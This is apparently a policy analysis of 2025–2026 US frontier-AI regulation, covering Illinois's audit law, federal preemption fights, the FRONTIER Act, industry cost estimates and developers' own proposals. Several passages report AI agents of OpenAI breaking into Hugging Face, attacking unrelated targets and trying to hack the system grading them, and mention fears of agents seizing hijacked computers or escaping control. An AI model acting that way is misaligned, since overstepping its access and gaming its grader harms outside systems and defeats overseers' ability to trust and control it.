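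The most likely reason is uniformity, since the laws in Illinois, California and New York have nearly identical definitions and duties. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. In April Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that the three states could create "a de facto national direction of travel", which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A company that must already publish a framework in California would have to pay for an annual audit but wouldn't need a different safety programme.

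The Illinois law also lets a developer meet its duties on incident reports, risk reduction and audits by complying with any equivalent federal rules, provided that those rules also require independent audits. California and New York offer this option only for incident reports. The Illinois provision is closer to the broad equivalence that OpenAI requested from Newsom in 2025, but it lacks the exemption OpenAI wanted for developers that sign the EU Code.

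The limited scope of the audits probably mattered too. In 2024, Anthropic worried about the binding rules a state agency would write for auditors under SB 1047. Illinois instead refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and has them check compliance with the company's own framework. Both companies had also accepted independent outside testing of their models when they signed the EU Code, so the Illinois audit was a smaller change for them than it might have been for Meta, which had refused to sign.

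The associations that opposed the audits may have been closer in their views to Google and Meta, which have belonged to several of them, than to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The bill to limit liability

OpenAI had also supported a separate Illinois bill that would have let developers avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm, according to anintent, which attributes this to another website, Ai2.work. This evidence is weak, and it doesn't show which harms the bill covered or what developers had to do to qualify.

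If the account is accurate, OpenAI's two positions are compatible, because a company could rationally accept yearly audits while trying much harder to avoid lawsuits over a disaster. Anintent describes audits as a cost and liability as a threat to a company's existence. The amounts at stake support that reading. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation of SB 315 is $3 million, whereas a single incident that meets the law's definition of a catastrophe could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

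The bill would also have weakened the deterrent that Anthropic relied on in its 2024 proposal for SB 1047. Careless developers would have much less to fear from a law that let them choose their precautions but removed their liability. Morrison Foerster lists no liability protection among the provisions of SB 315. The law stops Illinois cities from passing their own rules on frontier models.

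## What does industry want from Congress?

California, New York and Illinois all have frontier model laws, and a developer that sells nationwide has to follow all three. Much of the industry wants Congress to override, or "preempt", these laws. Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

Congress can preempt state laws by blocking them without replacing them (a moratorium), by setting one federal rule that states may not exceed (a ceiling), or by setting a minimum that they may exceed (a floor). Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as replacing state laws with national standards, which fits only some of the proposals since 2025. A company that wants a single set of rules would favor a moratorium or a ceiling, because a floor leaves stricter state laws in place.

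### Why companies want one rulebook

From 2027, a large developer will have to meet different state deadlines for reporting incidents, help pay for New York's oversight office and prepare for the Illinois audits. A federal law could replace all this with one regulator and one set of forms. It could also stop other states from passing stricter rules, such as the ban on releasing dangerous models that New York's legislature approved in 2025.

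OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 for preemption of state laws, warning that they risked "bogging down innovation". More than 781 AI bills were then pending in state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). CCIA later counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

These totals are little help in judging rules for frontier models. CCIA's data end in July 2025, before any of the three states had enacted its frontier law, so the 131 laws include none of them. The three laws are also nearly identical, and where they differ, a developer can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. CCIA warned that a company might have to leave one state to obey another, but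 it didn't name two laws that would force this choice.

The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a California privacy rule on algorithms that is projected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. He also reports that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. That survey doesn't measure what the laws cost, but a bank or an employer with offices in several states could well face different rules for the same software, and overriding SB 53 wouldn't change that.

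### From the moratorium to the White House framework

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. The moratorium would have imposed no safety duties on developers in return.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that criticised the plan, describes how the text changed. An early version exempted criminal laws, but Senator Ted Cruz's Senate version did not. Both would have applied to every state, whether or not it accepted new federal broadband money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to the broadband programme. The think tank argued that the new wording still amounted to a blanket ban and probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at stake, not just the $500 million the bill added.

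The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn to add one to the annual defence bill. According to S&P Global (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that backed a moratorium through either that bill or an executive order. The bill passed without one.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply unless a court ruled otherwise. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a group of free-market organisations asked Congress in January for a "temporary federal preemption framework" while lawmakers worked towards a lasting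 national approach.

The White House sent Congress its own recommendations on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised the framework's urgency but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA was therefore keeping open the option of challenging a federal law too, if it demanded too much.

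### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA put a price on state regulation during the fight over the defence bill. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. The total has two parts:

- cheaper contracts: $1.3 trillion of professional services × 15% higher productivity for workers who use AI × 20% more adoption = $39 billion
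- extra tax: about $3.2 trillion of added GDP × 17.3%, the average federal share of GDP = $561 billion

The added GDP comes from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The forecast covers AI's entire effect on the economy, but Wagener credits all of it to preemption. His table includes the full 1.5% gain under preemption and none of it in the "baseline" economy.

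This would make sense only if state laws would eliminate all of AI's economic benefits for ten years. Wagener claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly" without preemption. If state laws would otherwise cut the gains by a tenth, preemption would be worth about $56 billion in tax revenue, but he offers no evidence for that fraction or any other.

The forecasters' own budget estimate is lower than his. In a very preliminary analysis, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI as a whole could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits also depend on spending, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Still, it is hard to see how removing one obstacle to AI could bring in $561 billion if AI as a whole improves the budget by $400 billion.

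The 17.3% tax rate is also doubtful. Much federal revenue comes from taxes on wages, so the government may collect a smaller share of the added GDP if AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a model by Yale researchers in which federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes if AI raises growth slowly, whereas Wagener's table shows an extra $47 billion that year. The Yale model produces a much larger gain, $216 billion, but only with rapid growth of 3.3% a year.

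The $39 billion estimate is smaller but no better supported. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, without saying why. His calculation also works only if 20 more of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 out of 100 already do, a 20% increase adds only eight, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from cheaper contracts and $204 billion from tax. The May paper calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would be worth $120 billion in one year, then multiplied that by ten. But extra growth accumulates, so the gain in the tenth year should be roughly ten times the gain in the first. The November paper accounts for this, which is the better method and the main reason its total is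 higher. Both papers make the basic mistake of treating the whole benefit of AI as the benefit of preemption.

Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he chose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. But choosing a low forecast doesn't establish how much of that effect depends on state law.

Even if the estimate were sound, it would be a poor argument for the bills that followed. It assumes that Congress would override every state law aimed at AI, including those on how businesses use it. Both of the main House bills of 2026 would leave most of those laws in place.

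### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026. The draft begins with rules for frontier models and also covers subjects such as education and the workforce. Unlike the moratorium, it offers the public something in exchange for preemption.

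The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, and report accidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Independent verification organizations" licensed by the centre would audit these developers twice a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also protect whistleblowers.

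In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate the use of AI and enforce their laws on civil rights, labour, privacy and copyright. The draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, along with parts of another California law on watermarks.

Accounts differ on what would have happened to the state frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says the draft would not override the Illinois law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The second account is more reliable because it draws on a sponsor's own explanation. In practice, federal duties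 would have replaced the state ones.

Few of the groups that commented on the draft liked it. NetChoice had long opposed state AI laws, but it criticised what the draft would require in exchange for removing them. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said that the "aggressive auditing regime" and the duty to share data could expose trade secrets and private records. BSA had raised much the same objection to audits in California.

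Labour unions and consumer groups objected to the draft's three-year preemption of state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the audits but wanted states to keep leading. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter".

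### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier section and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The new bill narrowed the preemption and made the duties much heavier.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
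| Safety framework | Published | Published, and must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | Audits twice a year | Annual audit, plus continuous assessment of the very largest developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an emergency order |
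| State laws blocked | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the bill's three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers would also need a framework, an annual audit and an entry in a federal register. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess them continuously.

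The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI in that time would count as large under the bill, although the state laws would give it only the lighter duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that the bill focused on a "handful of companies" and spared start-ups, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would spare nearly all start-ups, but not the best funded.

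Several of the duties go beyond the three state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states let each developer decide how strict its framework is. Anthropic had opposed this kind of official standard in SB 1047 because it thought the science was too immature. Developers would also have to report any unauthorised access to model weights, even if nobody was hurt. BSA's earlier complaint about trivial reports would apply to this requirement.

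The penalties could also grow quickly. A developer that violated its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million for one violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

Unlike the Illinois auditors, the verification organisations would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, but the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding.

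This arrangement would give developers some protection. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could go to court.

### Who backed the FRONTIER Act

On 28 July, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, which quotes praise for the bill from nine organisations. They include think tanks, safety groups such as Encode, and two organisations that promote independent checks on AI, Fathom and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, later backed the bill because the preemption was narrower, according to Trahan's office.

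None of the nine was a trade association or an AI developer. This doesn't prove that companies opposed the bill, since Trahan's office chose whom to quote and had no reason to publish criticism. The Washington Examiner's account of reactions to the June draft quotes NetChoice but no developer. A company can also keep its position on a federal bill private more easily, because no register like California's covers federal bills.

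The associations had an obvious reason to hold back. Google and Meta have both belonged to CCIA, and both would probably be in the bill's top tier and face heavy duties. Other members mostly use AI or sell products built on it, and the bill would give them little relief because the state laws that affect them would remain.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), shows why some safety advocates were also unhappy with the bill. ARI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI safeguards, pointed out that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the market for federal verification would take years to develop. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Until that market developed, developers would have fewer duties than before the bill passed. ARI also objected to letting developers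 make the first decision about releasing a dangerous model, and noted that the bill gives whistleblowers no route to report concerns.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill since its referral to two committees in July. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

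### The September letter to the Senate

Twenty organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, while the Senate was working on its own framework. ARI (2026) published the letter, whose signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

They demanded that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also called for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Finally, they wanted Congress to set minimum standards without replacing strong state laws with "weaker federal standards".

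The first demand goes further than the state laws the groups wanted to protect. The groups argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept their commitments. This is a strong argument for audits but a weaker one for detailed government standards, because officials who can't see what a model does will struggle to write good rules for it. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements are a plausible compromise because they would prevent empty frameworks without prescribing every test.

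A federal floor is easier to defend than a ceiling. If Congress sets a weak ceiling, states cannot pass stronger rules, and Congress may not return to the subject for years. A floor lets states respond sooner, though companies would have more rules to follow.

### What a federal floor would change

On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause to "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does. By 29 November she had not released the full text.

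Under the July version, developers would have accepted audits, federal standards and daily penalties, and in exchange no state could have added to their duties on the same subjects. The November version keeps the federal obligations but removes most of the protection from state law. If the final bill required an annual audit, for example, a state could still require one every six months. A state could also try again to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

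A federal floor also creates some legal uncertainty. A state law might have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but cover fewer incidents, and it is not obvious which is "more protective". Courts might have to compare the laws clause by clause. A group that wants one rulebook could reasonably conclude that a floor would only add another regulator.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for frontier models. The federal bill is stricter than the state laws on many points, so a company that complied with it would already meet much of what the states require. States might also see less need for new laws if the federal one worked well. But companies want certainty about future laws as much as relief from present ones, and a federal floor can't provide that certainty because states could still pass stricter laws.

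Politics now favours a floor. Democrats will control the House when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before then, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast expected Schruers to argue for a single standard at its conference on 1 December, and listed CCIA's willingness to accept a floor as one of the open questions.

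### What the associations have offered

Broadband Breakfast also asked what industry would accept in exchange for preemption: audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protection. The question was still open 17 months after the Senate's vote. CCIA's two papers on the benefits of preemption propose no federal duty to replace the state laws. The free-market groups wanted preemption first and a lasting national approach later. NetChoice objected to audits even in a bill that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

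This was a reasonable bargaining position while unconditional preemption seemed possible. Since the Senate's 99–1 vote and the failed defence bill attempt, it has left the associations with little influence over the terms of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's sponsors rewrote the preemption clause twice to satisfy its critics.

Some developers have been more flexible. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory federal rules for advanced AI, and both it and Anthropic had already supported an Illinois law requiring audits. NetChoice still opposed such audits in June.

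## When AI developers ask for regulation, what do they propose?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers.

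None of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois goes that far. Even SB 1047 would have let a developer release a model without anyone's permission, though a court might later have ruled the release unlawful. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it was a state bill, which is consistent with wanting a federal agency. Altman's reaction to the EU AI Act is harder to reconcile with his testimony. Eight days after testifying, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

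Microsoft published its own licensing plan the same month, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Under the plan, developers of highly capable models would notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and test the models before release. The data centres running these models would need licences too, and cloud providers would have to know who their customers were. Microsoft later lobbied against SB 1047, a 2024 bill that included a similar customer check.

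By 2025 Altman no longer favoured requiring government approval. At a hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval would be, and Altman answered "disastrous".

In 2026, the US government introduced something close to licensing without passing a law. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system that gives the government early access to the most capable models. The final order cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The administration also used export controls that month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. In August, it reportedly completed the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, as the Center for American Progress notes. A licensing law would at least have specified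 the standards developers had to meet.

### How well did companies keep their 2023 promises?

While Congress considered licensing, the White House asked companies for voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, including to have employees and outsiders test their models by attacking them, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

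*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the eight commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company took steps to protect children. A company got a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count.

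The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple did worst with 13% (four indicators). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. The promise with the lowest average score was protecting model weights, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero by not disclosing it, and it might have good reasons to keep quiet. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the promise on weights hardly applied to them. The scores could also be too high, because they relied on companies' statements about themselves without checking them.

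Wang and colleagues found that the White House created no way to monitor the promises, which is the finding that matters most for later proposals. They recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and be publicly verifiable, for instance through a report after six months.

### Transparency or a voluntary partnership

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) is a narrower proposal. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests. The law would also protect whistleblowers and forbid companies from lying about whether they followed their frameworks. Anthropic suggested covering companies above about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. It did not ask for mandatory audits or government power to block a release.

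California's SB 53 closely resembled Anthropic's plan, and the company endorsed the bill that September. However, Anthropic was asking for little that it didn't already do.

OpenAI moved further from its 2023 proposal for a compulsory licence. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state rules for companies that took part. In its August letter to Governor Newsom, it applied the same idea to California. By September 2026 it wanted compulsory federal rules again.

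### Amodei's case for slowing down

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

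Amodei wrote that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong, but that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on the pace of development agreed among democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Some forms of the second would need government support because they were "legally challenging", presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

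Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) said the warnings ran into "political intransigence in Washington".

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes its main elements:

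- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public".
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
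- A much more capable model would have to wait before its developer used it to improve later models.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). It is meant to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement by giving people time to examine each model before it helps build the next. Amodei still opposed a complete pause, which he considered infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

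Amodei's proposal to let officials block a model or stop a training run is a large change from Anthropic's position on SB 1047, when it wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only in narrow cases. The term "unacceptable risk" is about as vague as the "unreasonable risk" in New York's 2025 bill, which NetChoice had called dangerously ambiguous. Amodei tried to limit the power by requiring a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had a particular interest in that safeguard after it had to withdraw two models in June.

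Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei proposed for all companies, so Anthropic has tested only a mild version of its own rule. Stanton reports that Amodei wrote that voluntary steps like these are not enough, because one company that doesn't cooperate can put the public at risk.

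Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November plan met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", while VandeHei and Allen wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day. Both reports can be right, because a company can want strict limits without supporting the ones Amodei proposed. OpenAI's leaders said that developers should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. That aim is similar to Amodei's, but it doesn't commit them to a waiting period or a government veto.

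### The draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress

Anthropic had already shown congressional offices a much weaker draft bill, a confidential text that Politico obtained in October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

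Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

Suppose tests showed that a model could help a novice with most of the steps in making a biological weapon, but nobody knew of a plot to use it. The government might well call that an unacceptable risk under Amodei's November outline. Under the October draft, officials would have had to show that the danger was imminent, which would be difficult before the model's release.

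Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill. He argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. That is plausible, because the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and the draft would have limited the government's power to a short list of extreme cases.

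Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June policy framework into legislative language for a few offices working on the subject. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill tells legislators what a company is asking for. The newness of Amodei's ideas explains why the draft had no speed limit, but not why it so tightly restricted the government's power to block a model.

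Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the text. In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes. According to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026), he said that congressional offices had asked for the language, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the draft himself. If so, the draft is poor evidence of Amodei's own views, though it is still good evidence of what his company's lobbyists were offering Congress.

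### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

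The accord created no legal requirements, though it raised the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the president's AI task force on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that they must set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December but face no penalty if they don't. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for the internal controls and reviews by the boards are due in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors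 before agreeing on the standards for what the auditors will examine.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | The six companies that signed | Every frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue |
| Start | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Annual audits from January 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls work | Compliance with the law's framework requirements, and how well internal controls work |
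| Auditor's independence | Required in general terms | No financial interest in the developer; fee can't depend on the result |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The board's equivalent is not specified; the state and the public get a redacted report |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |

Suppose an auditor finds that a company failed to notice one of its models breaking into outside systems. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the committee does nothing, the company has broken a promise but not the law, and the public may never find out. In Illinois, the company would have to publish a summary and send the state a redacted report, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had broken the law.

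Under the accord, the companies should have auditors a year before the Illinois audits begin, and a voluntary scheme can change quickly as auditors learn what to look for. The accord is a bigger step for Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, than for most of the other companies. It improves on the 2023 commitments by adding an outside check and, since December, deadlines, but it doesn't adopt the recommendation to let the public verify the results.

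### Where developers went further than their associations

By the end of 2026, some AI developers or their leaders had endorsed measures that associations they have belonged to still opposed or had never proposed.

| Measure | Developers in 2026 | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | All six signatories accepted voluntary ones; OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the Illinois law | NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress called the Illinois requirement premature |
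| Binding federal safety rules | OpenAI and Anthropic asked for them | CCIA's papers on preemption offered no federal safety duty in return |
| Government power to block a model | Amodei proposed it | NetChoice attacked the "unreasonable risk" standard in New York's release ban in 2025 |
| A slower pace of development | Amodei proposed it; Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed his September call | Eight groups objected in 2025 that audits and checks before release would slow development |

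The contrast is clearest on audits, which the associations had opposed in Illinois partly because no certified auditors existed. Google and Meta then promised in September to hire outside auditors, and on 3 December they agreed to do so by the end of the month. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since a company can agree the scope of a voluntary audit with the auditor, whereas a vague standard in a law can lead to a penalty. But the companies' commitments weaken the claim that nobody is available to do the work, especially as Illinois gave auditors much longer to prepare.

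AI executives and trade associations may disagree less about slowing down than they appear to. Hassabis can support a slower pace without changing what Google's lobbyists ask for, and legislators can't tell from an executive's endorsement of a general call which clause the company would accept. The associations also represent many businesses that buy AI and would gain little from a slower industry.

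### A change of mind or a strategy?

The safety incidents of 2026 gave developers good reasons to change their minds about regulation. Before July, the danger of a model breaking into another company's systems during a test was mostly hypothetical. OpenAI's models did this in July, and in August the company asked California for tougher security rules. In his September essay, Amodei cited the same break-in as one of his two reasons for calling for regulation and acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. He published the essay before the Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the new majority can't have prompted his first call.

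Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantages. A two-month delay in training sets a company back when competitors are releasing stronger models, and evaluators with employee-like access may find things a company would rather keep private. The 2026 proposals extend Anthropic's earlier positions, since it came to view SB 1047 favorably and endorsed SB 53.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. In September, he had described the alarm about AI as a political ploy. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which helped start the debate, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the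 companies wanted to block new competitors.

Some evidence supports them. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead. He also wants the government to crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That would protect Anthropic's business as well as its safeguards.

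Sacks made a more specific objection to the October draft, which treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His concern is reasonable, because the draft's threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and training at that scale gets cheaper as chips improve. Legislators could fix this by adding a revenue or spending threshold, as the states and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did.

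The capture theory explains the waiting period less well, because the rule would delay whichever company had just trained a much more capable model, while a competitor a few months behind could keep working with its existing models. A leader trying only to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule. Sacks is not neutral either, since venture capitalists profit from start-ups that regulation might slow down, and he objected to the 90-day federal review.

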